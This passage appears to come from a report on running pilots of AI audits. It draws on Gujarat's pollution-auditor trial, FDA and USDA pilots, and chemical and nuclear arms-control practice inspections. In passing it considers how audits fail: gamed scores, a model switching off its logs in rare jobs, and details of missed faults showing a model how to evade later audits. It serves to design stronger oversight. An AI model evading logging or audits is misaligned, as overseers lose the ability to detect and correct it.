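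Organisers should decide early how to score an evasive answer, because an AI auditor could avoid ever being wrong by writing "needs further investigation" on every file. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 planted cases at the same laboratory, in which examiners never wrongly matched two items or wrongly ruled out a match. But when the items came from different guns, the examiners answered "inconclusive" 74% of the time. The laboratory accepts that answer, partly because it had made some items hard on purpose, and on that basis its examiners had a perfect record. If only correct exclusions count, they succeeded with 26% of these pairs.

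### Comparing two teams

Organisers can estimate how many real faults the auditors miss, not just planted ones, by having two teams examine the same material separately and comparing the faults they find. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Suppose one team reports 12 gaps and the other reports 10, with six on both lists, so together they have found 16. The second team found six of the first team's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of the gaps. If its 10 findings are half of the total, there are about 20 gaps, including about four that neither team found. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6.

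With numbers this small, the estimate is imprecise. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to 19, with a standard error of about three, so the true total could be 16 or 25. Software engineers use the method to decide whether to keep inspecting a document for defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors.

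False findings make the estimate too high. If three of the gaps that only the first team reported turn out not to be real, the estimate falls from 20 to 9 × 10 / 6, or 15, so someone has to confirm the findings first. Teams with the same training and habits make the estimate too low, because they find the same easy gaps and overlap too much. The calculation also leaves out faults that neither team can detect. If a company had hidden ten more from both teams, the estimate would still be 20. Organisers who suspect concealment should therefore plant some well-hidden faults as well.

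The two auditors in the proposed comprehension pilot would run each audit together, so they would count as one team. Two teams could instead prepare separately and each question the staff for half of the same meeting while the other waits outside. Holding a second meeting later would not work well, because the staff could study in between.

### Checking that graders agree

Auditors who hear the same answers should give similar grades. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors grade separately before they talk. That is the right order, because the second grader may otherwise defer to the first. In some firearms cases, the Houston laboratory similarly hides the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second.

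Two auditors can meet the 90% target for agreement without agreeing on a single deficiency if nearly every area passes. Twenty-two audits with five graded areas each produce 110 pairs of grades. If one auditor marks five areas as deficient and the other marks five different ones, they still agree on the remaining 100, or 91%. The organisers should therefore also report agreement on the areas that at least one auditor marked as deficient, which is zero here, or use a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is slightly negative here. Even perfect agreement would show only that the grading rules are clear, because a fluent team can fool both auditors.

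### Asking for records without warning

Auditors also need records, but a company with an excellent record-keeping policy may still be unable to reconstruct a particular case. Kostakis Bouzoukas's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, March 2026) proposes testing for this with a "proof drill". An examiner asks for the file on one recent decision that an AI system influenced, and the organisation has a fixed time to produce it. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work.

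The file has to show four things:

- what the system received and produced, what people changed and what they did as a result, with times
- which version of the system was running, with which instructions and settings
- where the most important inputs came from
- who was responsible, what they checked and what they changed afterwards

If something is missing, a named person has to fix the gap, and the examiner then repeats the drill. Bouzoukas stresses that a gap is not proof of wrongdoing.

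In a pilot, the examiner should choose the case and give the company no notice of the drill. A company that knows in advance which file the examiner wants can tidy it, as PIP's staff did before TÜV Rheinland's announced visits. The organisers can record how many requests the company met in full and how long each one took.

Drills are good at exposing records that are missing everywhere, but poor at finding rare gaps. If a model switches off its log in one job out of 200, ten drills have about a 5% chance of including such a job. A complete file may also be false, so the examiner needs to check it against a source that the company does not control, such as a cloud provider's usage records. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat similarly checked official auditors' pollution readings by taking their own measurements after the auditors had left.

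### Publishing the result

The organisers should commit to publication before they know the result, and the contract should not let the developer veto it. Mellor and colleagues recommend a table that lists each criterion with its result, and an explanation of any criteria that changed during the pilot. For an audit pilot, the organisers should also report how many faults were planted, how many the auditors found, how many sound cases they wrongly failed, and which planned audits never took place. A full description of a missed fault could show a developer or a model how to evade the next audit, and would make the fault unusable in later audits. The counts pose little of that risk, so the organisers can publish them immediately and release the descriptions once they stop using the faults.

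The report should also explain why the auditors missed problems. Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025), a guide for officials, points out that a pilot of a sound idea can fail because of poor delivery. If the auditors missed six planted faults because the developer sent the code two weeks late, the organisers should fix the access terms and run the trial again. But if the auditors had everything they asked for and still passed teams that had barely read their own code, better access will not fix the audit.

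## What have trials of audits and inspections in other industries shown?

A live trial can show whether auditors still report truthfully when a client's money is at stake, which a dry run cannot. In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, changed the rules for hiring, paying and checking auditors at about half of 473 factories and kept the old rules at the rest. The auditors earned their living from these audits, and the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. Auditors working under the new rules filed far fewer false reports, and the factories they audited later polluted less.

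### Gujarat's auditors before the reform

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. Every year, each factory with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and filed a report with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit.

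Factories chose and paid their own auditors, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. Auditors and factory managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Factories that stayed under the old rules paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples they reported.

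The Board's staff considered the audit reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then unsuccessfully asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the Board wasn't following up on them.

### Four changes at once

The researchers chose at random which factories would come under the new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
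- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for real measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those of the colleges.

For the repeat measurements, called back-checks, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but the back-checks were unannounced. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who made up the readings on ten visits had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of being back-checked on at least one of them.

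A single mismatch between an auditor's reading and the back-check proves little, because a factory's emissions vary from week to week. The researchers therefore scored each auditor on averages, which tend to cancel out honest differences but not a habit of rounding down. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of their spread, so that they could combine pollutants in one score. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

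The researchers also had to check auditors' work under the old rules, so near the end of the second year they sent the same colleges to a sample of the comparison factories. They did not warn the auditors, pass the results to the Board or use them to set anyone's pay. Without these visits, the researchers could have compared what auditors reported under the two sets of rules, but not how accurate the reports were.

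### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, the fine dust and droplets in chimney smoke. They reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of factories were in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Auditors had apparently been inventing numbers low enough to pass but high enough to look plausible. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

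The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where the back-checks found 14%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors were not the explanation. Because the firms were already able to do the job, a pilot that tested only their competence, for example by asking them to measure a known sample, would not have revealed the problem.

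About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the factories' pollution themselves. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules, almost entirely because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty comparison factories account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the gap to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings are genuine, since these factories had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

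The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The Board's penalties probably explain why. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Accurate reports therefore exposed mainly the dirtiest factories to serious penalties. If the Board had never punished anyone, the reform might have made reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

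The trial can't show which of the four changes caused the results, because there were too few factories to test each change separately. Some evidence suggests that back-checks and pay for accuracy helped. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors who had recently had a back-check at a comparison factory became more accurate at such factories. The higher fee alone probably did little, because a proper audit cost an auditor on average about 26,000 rupees more than a faked one, and the new rules raised the fee by only 21,000.

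The four parts also supported one another. If clients choose their auditors, leniency still helps an auditor win business, even with back-checks. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even an auditor with no say over clients has a reason to make up numbers. An overseer who adopts only the back-checks therefore can't cite Gujarat as evidence that they will work.

The researchers avoided some practical problems by running the lottery themselves and paying the auditors with money they had raised for the study. A government would have to find that money every year and keep factories from influencing the lottery. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually begin to collude with auditors. Roughly three in ten factories filed no audit under either set of rules, so the reform did not fix the kind of failure to report that defeated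 New York's hiring law. Even so, the researchers tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300.

Back-checks would be easier to apply to AI than the lottery. In Gujarat, the colleges had to measure different smoke than the auditor had measured. With AI, a second team can read exactly the same records of a model's work as the first, so a discrepancy is harder to explain away. However, no instrument measures whether a model is safe enough to release, so a back-check could catch an auditor who misreports the records but would be much less effective against one who reads them correctly and reaches a lenient conclusion.

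Assigning auditors by lottery requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and each factory visit took about a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors must first spend time learning a client's business. AI is probably one of these fields, because auditors must learn how a developer works.

### Why extra inspections changed less

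Alongside the audit reform, the same team tested the simpler remedy of increasing government inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team and the regulator doubled the inspection rate at a group of factories, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

A 2014 working-paper version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reports that these factories were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking the rules. But the regulator became no better at identifying extreme polluters, so the experiment would have looked like a success if it had been judged only by inspections and citations, the usual measures of an inspectorate's work.

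Duflo and colleagues attribute the small change in compliance to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most as often as ten times a year. The extra inspections were assigned without using those expectations. The researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. This estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that compliance barely changed. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

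The audit reform assigned auditors to factories at random, so managers could no longer choose who examined them. In the inspection experiment, extra visits were assigned at random, even though inspectors had some idea where to look. A body that tests AI models could make the same mistake as the inspection experiment by doubling its number of tests and spreading them evenly over uses that nobody has reason to worry about.

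### Three pilots run by regulators

Regulators seldom have the team of economists and hundreds of factories needed for a large randomised trial. The three pilots in the table are closer to what an AI oversight body could manage. They relied on volunteers, and none randomly assigned participants to old or new rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, took part in the first with regulators from four other countries and ran the second alone. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ran the third.

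| Pilot | Question | Participants | Measure | What the regulator did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Single Audit Program, 2014–2016 | Can one audit of a device manufacturer serve the regulators of five countries? | 13 auditing organisations and 161 manufacturing sites | Numerical targets, mostly for the audit reports, the procedure and participation | Put the programme into operation in January 2017 |
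| Software precertification, 2017–2022 | Can a regulator that has vetted a software company review its products more lightly? | 9 companies | Appraisals of the companies, at first without fixed criteria, and comparisons with ordinary product reviews | Ended the pilot and said a new approach would need legislation |
| Meat and poultry inspection, from 1998 | Can plant employees take over the sorting of carcasses from government inspectors with no loss of safety or quality? | Up to 20 chicken, 5 turkey and 5 hog plants | Contamination and other defects on carcasses | Proposed a new system for chickens and turkeys in 2012 and stood by it after criticism |

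### The single audit: published targets, some of them missed

Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States each have their own rules for companies that make medical devices. In the single audit programme, a private auditing organisation examines a manufacturer once, and the five countries' regulators use the result. One of the 13 organisations in the pilot was TÜV Rheinland's North American arm, whose German parent had certified PIP's breast implants.

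The FDA's plan for its medical device audit pilot called for criteria set in advance. The FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017) reports on each of the eight criteria. The programme met five, missed two and dropped one.

One of the misses was on the question that the pilot existed to answer. The target was for more than 80% of audit reports to be good enough for every regulator to base a decision on. Four regulators each read the same 61 reports, and only 36 of these, or 59%, satisfied all four. Had the true rate been 80%, about 49 reports would have passed, so bad luck is not a plausible excuse. (Canada took no part in this test because it acts on certificates and does not use the reports.)

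In its defence, the FDA said that three of the four regulators had each found enough of the reports usable. That is much easier to achieve than satisfying all four, which is the purpose of a single audit. If each regulator independently accepted 90% of reports, only 66% would satisfy all four. The FDA's better argument was that many of the inadequate reports became usable once the auditors supplied more information. The programme revised its report template and added guidance on technical files and sterile devices, but the final report gives no results from a retest.

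The other missed target was for at least 10% of about 3,300 manufacturers to join, and fewer than 5% did. The dropped criterion would have required the regulators to reach consistent conclusions about the same reports. They decided this was impossible because each applied different rules. That may be true, but it is a problem for a programme built on a shared audit.

In two of the five successes, the programme met its targets for how few steps in its procedures needed correction because no auditor or regulator had formally asked for a change. However, the report mentions "anecdotal reports" of problems with one of those procedures.

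The pilot's eight criteria tested whether audit reports could support a decision, but none measured whether auditors found the defects that were there. In the best result, 88% of sampled reports met the programme's requirements for format and content. A complete, well-organised report on a factory that had hidden its industrial silicone could have counted towards that figure.

Canada announced in December 2015, more than a year before the pilot ended, that it would replace its own audit scheme with the new one. The programme began full operation on 1 January 2017, six months before the final report came out, when only three of the 13 auditing organisations were fully recognised. The regulators' council judged that the pilot had shown the programme was viable, according to a statement quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy. The FDA continued to accept the audits in place of its own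 routine inspections. The number of participating sites doubled in the following six months, but this growth is weak evidence that the audits were good, because Canada's decision had given companies a strong reason to join.

### Precertification: a pilot without the necessary powers

The FDA normally reviews medical software one product at a time, although companies may update it far more often than they would redesign a pacemaker. The FDA's precertification pilot explored whether the agency could assess a company's working methods once, keep monitoring its performance data, and then review each new product less extensively.

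A US agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more parties the same questions. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) cites that rule to explain why its pilot had nine participants, a number that had little to do with statistics.

Part of the design was good. The FDA planned to build a mock application for a product from what it had learned about the company, then compare the result with that of a full ordinary review. Only the ordinary review would count, so a mistake in the new method could not put a dangerous product on the market. An AI testing body could try out a new protocol in the same way, alongside its existing one.

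In practice, the pilot produced little to compare. The agency could formally use the new approach only on a legal route meant for new types of device, and the nine participating companies had few of those. Any special conditions it set for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot. The agency could not require participants to hand over more than existing law already required. They volunteered a lot of information, but in forms that were hard to compare.

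The FDA also began its appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early. This was a reasonable way to explore the subject, and it led to a list of 250 possible measures of a company's performance. But the FDA concluded that the first appraisals were too vague to inform regulatory decisions, and that it would have to set criteria in advance if it ever used appraisals routinely.

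The final report nevertheless found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and that such reviews were especially valuable for new or high-risk ones. This is a caution for anyone who hopes to judge AI developers by their safety culture and test their models less. The FDA also learned that its reviewers could work with either a bare statement that a company had passed or a detailed account of the appraisal, but that a high-level summary raised more questions than it answered.

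In September 2022, the FDA ended its software Pre-Cert pilot and concluded that the approach was impractical under current law. An expert had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. McCarty (2022), in *FDA’s software pre-cert program to advance only incrementally*, writes that people had always presumed the FDA would need help from Congress. A bill then before Congress offered no such powers. The agency said it would keep developing policies and tools within existing law.

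Lawyers could have spent a few weeks in 2017 listing what the law would let the FDA do if the pilot succeeded. The pilot might still have been worth running, since evidence can help persuade a legislature. But the agency could then have designed it to answer the questions Congress would ask, such as whether the lighter review misses dangerous products, instead of trying to fit a new system into an old law.

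### Meat inspection: fifteen years of data, little of it analysed

In American slaughterhouses, government inspectors have traditionally stood along the line and examined every carcass. In 1997, the USDA said it needed to make companies more responsible for finding defects. In 1998, it began trials in which plant employees sorted the carcasses and fewer inspectors checked their work. It promised to evaluate the trials thoroughly before deciding whether to change the rules.

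A dispute over legal powers interrupted this pilot too. The inspectors' union sued in April 1998, and in June 2000 an appeals court ruled that federal law did not allow plant employees to replace government inspectors in judging carcasses. USDA had to put at least one inspector back on every line, and its contractor had to collect new data.

GAO's *Food Safety* (2001) found that USDA's pilot of a new inspection system at chicken plants could not show whether the system was better than the old one. Sixteen plants volunteered, but five left after a contractor measured their performance under the old system, and USDA did not use them as a comparison group. The remaining 11 also made other changes, such as adding antimicrobial rinses, so nobody could tell whether an improvement came from the new inspections or from those changes. The contractor tested for bacteria for only six weeks per plant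 and never between January and April, although levels of bacteria such as *Salmonella* vary with the seasons.

Two large plants with several slaughter lines offered to run half of them under the old system and half under the new. This would have been an easy way to compare the systems with the same birds, season and management. USDA turned down the offer. It wanted each plant to have a single system, partly because running two would have been too difficult, and both plants withdrew.

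The results differed depending on who collected the data. At each plant, vets from USDA's contractor first re-examined about 2,000 carcasses that had already passed government inspection, to see what the inspectors had missed. The contractor's data show that under the new system, none of the 11 plants met all seven of the pilot's standards for safety and quality, and only one met the zero-tolerance standard for faecal contamination. Most plants had failed that standard under the old system as well. *Salmonella* results got worse at five plants and better at two. Data that USDA's own inspectors collected, however, show that seven of ten plants met six of the seven standards. GAO judged the results inconclusive, but USDA had already announced that the early results were favourable and that it expected to propose new rules for all chicken plants in 2002.

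Those rules took another decade to appear, which gave USDA time to collect better evidence. It collected a great deal, but when it evaluated the chicken plants against the pilot's standards in 2011, it used data from only two periods of about two years each. GAO's *Food Safety* (2013) explains that the records for most of the other years were on paper at the individual plants and would have taken too much work to compile.

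By then, USDA had a comparison group of 64 similar plants. *Salmonella* was significantly less common in the pilot plants from 2006 to 2008, but not in the two years after that. Officials could not say how many plants the figures for each year covered. They wrote no evaluation of the turkey plants, because five were too few to reveal much. In January 2012, USDA nonetheless proposed a new system for chickens and turkeys, and said it was based on experience with both. USDA did not disclose in the proposal that it had estimated the cost to 335 plants using a 2001 survey that 12 chicken plants had answered.

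USDA rejected the suggestion that its case was weak. Government Executive's *USDA* (2013) quotes the department's reply that faecal contamination appeared about half as often in the pilot plants, that *Salmonella* was 20% less common there, and that the new system would prevent at least 5,000 illnesses a year. These figures may be right, but the plants had volunteered, and the cleanest companies may have been the most willing to take part. In *USDA will not withdraw poultry rule despite GAO criticism*, USDA's head of food safety told The Hagstrom Report that the proposal rested on more than the pilot, and pointed out that GAO had not asked for its withdrawal. USDA accepted GAO's two recommendations, to disclose the limits of the data and to evaluate the hog pilot properly, and continued with the proposal.

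Australia had tested a similar change with less effort. Its sample was very small, but it compared three meat plants that adopted the new system with three that did not. It also required plant employees to complete about 600 hours of training and pass an exam before they took over from inspectors. Canada had no comparison group, but it admitted plants in phases, made them pass further audits, and kept plants under traditional inspection if they failed to qualify. USDA required no training and let plants stay in its pilot despite repeated violations.

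### Could the result have changed the decision?

Sponsors of a pilot often want the reform to succeed, which becomes a problem when they commit to it before the evidence arrives. After Canada's announcement, officials could still have used a poor result to improve the single audit, but they would have found it very hard to drop the audit. USDA's commitment was looser, but its pilot had a more serious defect, because almost any result could be explained away. If contamination fell, the rinses might be the reason. If violations rose, as they did at several plants, officials could reply that inspectors were now checking four times as many carcasses. Both explanations were reasonable, and nobody could rule them out without a proper comparison.

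Gujarat's result was much harder to dispute, because the comparison factories faced the same regulator and markets at the same time, and the back-checks did not depend on the honesty of the people being tested. If the reform had failed, the gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges' would have been as wide under the new rules as under the old. An oversight body with only five or six AI developers to examine cannot run a trial that large, but it can use much of the same method. It could run the old and new procedures side by side on different projects within the same company, as the two chicken plants offered to do, and have a second team recheck a random sample under both.

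The size and length of a pilot were poor guides to how much people learned from it. USDA's pilot ran for 15 years, but most of its records stayed in filing cabinets. The single audit pilot took three years, and the regulators' report described its failures in a form that lets outsiders dispute the verdict. This is valuable, even though the regulators went ahead after missing the most important target. Their report would have been more convincing if they had stated at the outset what they would do if they missed that target, and if someone other than the programme's sponsors had decided whether 59% was good enough.

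## What did arms-control inspectors learn from practice inspections?

Governments often rehearse arms-control inspections before any treaty requires them. In the late 1980s, British officials searched their own nuclear weapons sites as if looking for chemical weapons, and their methods for protecting secrets became part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Such rehearsals taught hosts and inspectors a lot about access, sampling and secrecy. Many countries have also practised the treaty's most powerful type of inspection, but a real one has apparently never taken place.

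Treaty inspections resemble AI oversight in ways that Gujarat's factory audits did not. A country under inspection has legitimate secrets and may be cheating. It must also agree to be inspected in the first place, whereas Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. Frontier AI developers also have secrets to keep from their evaluators, and they can refuse outside evaluation while it remains voluntary. The parallel weakens once a government makes audits compulsory.

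### Rehearsals before the chemical weapons treaty

Negotiators in Geneva spent the 1980s drafting a ban on chemical weapons. Routine inspections would cover the military sites and chemical plants that each country declared. Any member could also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not. The British government argued in *Chemical Weapons Convention Verification and Compliance* (1984) that challenge inspections were essential because routine inspections of declared sites would not necessarily reveal a violation.

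A challenge inspection might take foreign inspectors into a nuclear missile factory or a military command post. Governments wanted to know what such visits would reveal, so they held trial inspections at home. West Germany inspected a multi-purpose chemical plant in February 1989, according to its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989). By the end of July 1990, the Netherlands, East Germany and Czechoslovakia had all reported on practice challenge inspections.

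Britain had started earlier. The defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that the government had completed six practice challenge inspections at its own facilities in two years (Hansard (1990)). The inspections tested whether Britain could show that it was obeying the treaty without exposing unrelated military secrets. British teams played both the inspectors and the hosts.

In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, describes early exercises in which inspectors had to fight for access "inch by inch" and sometimes got into a building only to find it empty. This made them more suspicious, and they demanded still more access, so an honest host could look guilty just by resisting access.

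The British responded with a method called random selective access. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose 20% of the bunkers to enter. While staff covered sensitive features, the inspectors waited outside and checked that nobody carried anything out. At a site that developed and made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one especially sensitive building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors choose up to a fifth of them. They also covered some equipment, but only objects too small to hide anything relevant to the treaty. The inspection team included a nuclear scientist but could not work out what the building was for.

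If the hosts had hidden chemical weapons in one of the 40 zones, inspectors who chose eight at random would have missed them 80% of the time. Cooper therefore goes too far in arguing that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them. The chance of finding some rises to 69% with weapons in five zones and 92% with weapons in ten. The method is therefore good at exposing a large stockpile but poor at finding a single hidden item. It may still deter a government that cannot accept a one-in-five risk of exposure.

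The exercises, as Cooper describes them, tested whether an honest host could protect its secrets. Cooper doesn't mention anyone planting mock weapons for the inspectors to find, so the exercises don't appear to have tested whether inspectors could catch a dishonest host.

An AI auditor could use random selective access on a developer's internal projects, picking a fifth of them to inspect without warning. This would protect most of the company's secrets. The British inspectors could see how many bunkers there were, but an AI auditor would have to check the developer's list of projects against its records of computing use.

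### What the rehearsals changed

The exercises helped shape the draft treaty's rules on managed access, or letting inspectors in while limiting what they can see. Greco (1991) reports in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that four trials at military sites led Britain to conclude that inspectors could effectively examine even nuclear weapon stores without learning secrets. The United States ran two trials of an East German idea, under which inspections would become more intrusive in stages, each going ahead only if the results of the last one justified it.

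The final treaty, which opened for signature in 1993, allows hosts to remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a percentage of the buildings to inspect. Cooper had listed all four measures in 1990. This overlap strongly suggests that the British trials influenced the treaty, though it does not prove that they produced each clause.

Practice inspections helped less with disputes over power, because no exercise could show how much sovereignty a country ought to give up. In 1991 negotiators were still arguing about whether a host could refuse a challenge inspection, who would define the boundary of the site, and whether the accusing country could send an observer. Greco describes a joint proposal from Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States that would have required the host's approval for the final boundary. The negotiators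 eventually denied hosts the right to refuse, but allowed up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site.

The British government kept running exercises and collecting lessons from them. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a talk on these exercises by John Walker of the Foreign Office. Walker advised hosts that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, and that they should look up answers they don't know instead of guessing. Hosts who were too helpful could make inspectors suspect that they were being steered. He advised inspectors to look for anomalies, follow paper trails, and not focus on their equipment at the expense of the mission.

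Most of these trials were small. Tucker points out that the inspection teams had about ten members, but a real challenge inspection of a large site might need many more. So a group of 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington in May 2002 to talk through an invented case in which the United States suspects a country of making nerve agents at a 700-acre chemical complex.

The tabletop exercise raised two ordinary problems. The inspectorate needs to send 30 people, but only two airlines fly to the country, each with one flight a day and room for ten inspectors. Getting the whole team there would take two days. The inspectorate also has no separate budget for challenge inspections, so it would have to cancel routine visits later in the year to pay for this one. A trial with ten inspectors could easily have missed both problems.

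### Sampling, and the price of secrecy

The treaty required its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to take samples at plants that make certain chemicals with both military and commercial uses. Tucker writes in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* that the OPCW rarely did so in its first decade. Several countries claimed that sampling was voluntary, a claim Tucker says had no legal basis. In July 2006 the OPCW began an 18-month trial to make sampling more common.

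To protect companies' trade secrets, inspectors used software that compared each sample with a database of about 2,000 chemicals related to the treaty's lists and showed inspectors only the matches. But this meant a country could avoid detection by making a weapon that was not on the lists, as the Soviet Union had done with the novichok nerve agents. The treaty's members added novichoks to the lists only in 2019, the year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

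A developer could ask AI auditors to accept a similar filter, such as a tool that searches internal records and shows them only entries that match known kinds of misconduct. Such a tool would score well in any pilot where all the planted faults were of those kinds.

### Iraq and Programme 93+2

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Before 1991 its inspectors concentrated on material that countries had declared. Iraq had declared some nuclear facilities and built a secret weapons programme alongside them. The IAEA discovered the programme only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave it much wider powers to search Iraq and dismantle the programme.

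Environmental sampling was one of the most useful tools in Iraq. Inspectors wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for tiny particles of nuclear material. The Iraqi army had removed equipment from its nuclear sites, buried it in the desert and blown it up. Inspectors dug up the remains and used samples to link them to particular buildings.

North Korea then allowed inspectors to take swipe samples at its own facilities. It had declared that its small stock of plutonium came from a single round of processing. Particles in the samples suggested three rounds, and some of the plutonium matched nothing that North Korea had declared.

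Despite these successes, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member countries, was not ready to accept sampling everywhere. In *Implementing Programme 93+2*, an interview published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the official who led the reform recalls that the Board saw Iraq as a special disarmament mission. The IAEA still had to show that sampling was objective and practical in ordinary inspections.

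The IAEA's Programme 93+2, named for its start in December 1993 and its two-year deadline, ran field trials with the support of twelve or thirteen countries. Teams collected samples in and around many kinds of nuclear facility. Inspectors had tried water, plants and soil as well as surface swipes, but swipes were the best option, partly because they gave the different laboratories a consistent material to work with. The IAEA showed each country the results of the samples taken there and gave the Board a summary. Any Board member could read the full results in the programme leader's office, but only the Iranian and Israeli members did.

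The field trials tested a technique, but much of the reform depended on legal powers. In *Proactive or Reactive*, Mayhew explains that by June 1995 the IAEA had divided its proposals into those it could carry out immediately and those that needed new authority. The table shows what happened to some of the main ideas.

| Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access | The IAEA went ahead in 1995 under its existing powers |
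| Reports on more of a country's nuclear activities, including the manufacture of some equipment | Needed the 1997 Model Additional Protocol |
| Access to more places, including some without declared nuclear material | Needed the 1997 Model Additional Protocol |
| Reports on a long list of equipment with both nuclear and other uses | The IAEA dropped it after opposition, mainly from western Europe |
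| A right to question individuals | The IAEA dropped it because of conflicts with national constitutions |

Dividing the proposals in this way let the IAEA use its trial results quickly. The FDA, by contrast, spent years piloting a precertification system it had no power to adopt.

The second group of measures took two more years. At the first formal negotiating session, in July 1996, many delegations arrived unprepared and the talks broke down. The October session went so badly that IAEA officials doubted there would be an agreement. According to the programme's leader, President Clinton then called the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, and the heads of the two countries' delegations began working out compromises together. On 15 May 1997, the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that each country can choose to adopt.

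Mayhew gives much of the credit to constant consultation, the shock of Iraq, and negotiators' success in keeping politics out of technical questions. The leader's account suggests that political action was still needed to save the result. Another participant recalls, in PNNL's *Programme 93+2*, that countries thought the new measures were fine for North Korea but did not want them at home. Showing in field trials that swipes worked could not overcome that reluctance.

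Some of the compromises left lasting gaps, and the programme's leader considers the lack of reports on dual-use equipment the most important weakness in the system. The IAEA also told its members that the reforms would cost it nothing overall, which the leader calls a political decision that "could not be very well defended". The field trials had given the IAEA much better evidence about its laboratory methods than about its future budget.

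### Searching for an invented nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature, so its inspectors can only rehearse. If the treaty takes effect, a team of up to 40 will be able to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a secret underground explosion. The Vienna-based organisation preparing for these inspections has held two very large exercises.

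The first exercise took place in September 2008 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. The organisers invented a country called Arcania and a suspicious tremor on its territory. They kept the full story from the inspectors, who had to work out what had happened from measurements on the ground. The exercise exposed weaknesses in transport, equipment, and how the team combined its findings to decide where to search next.

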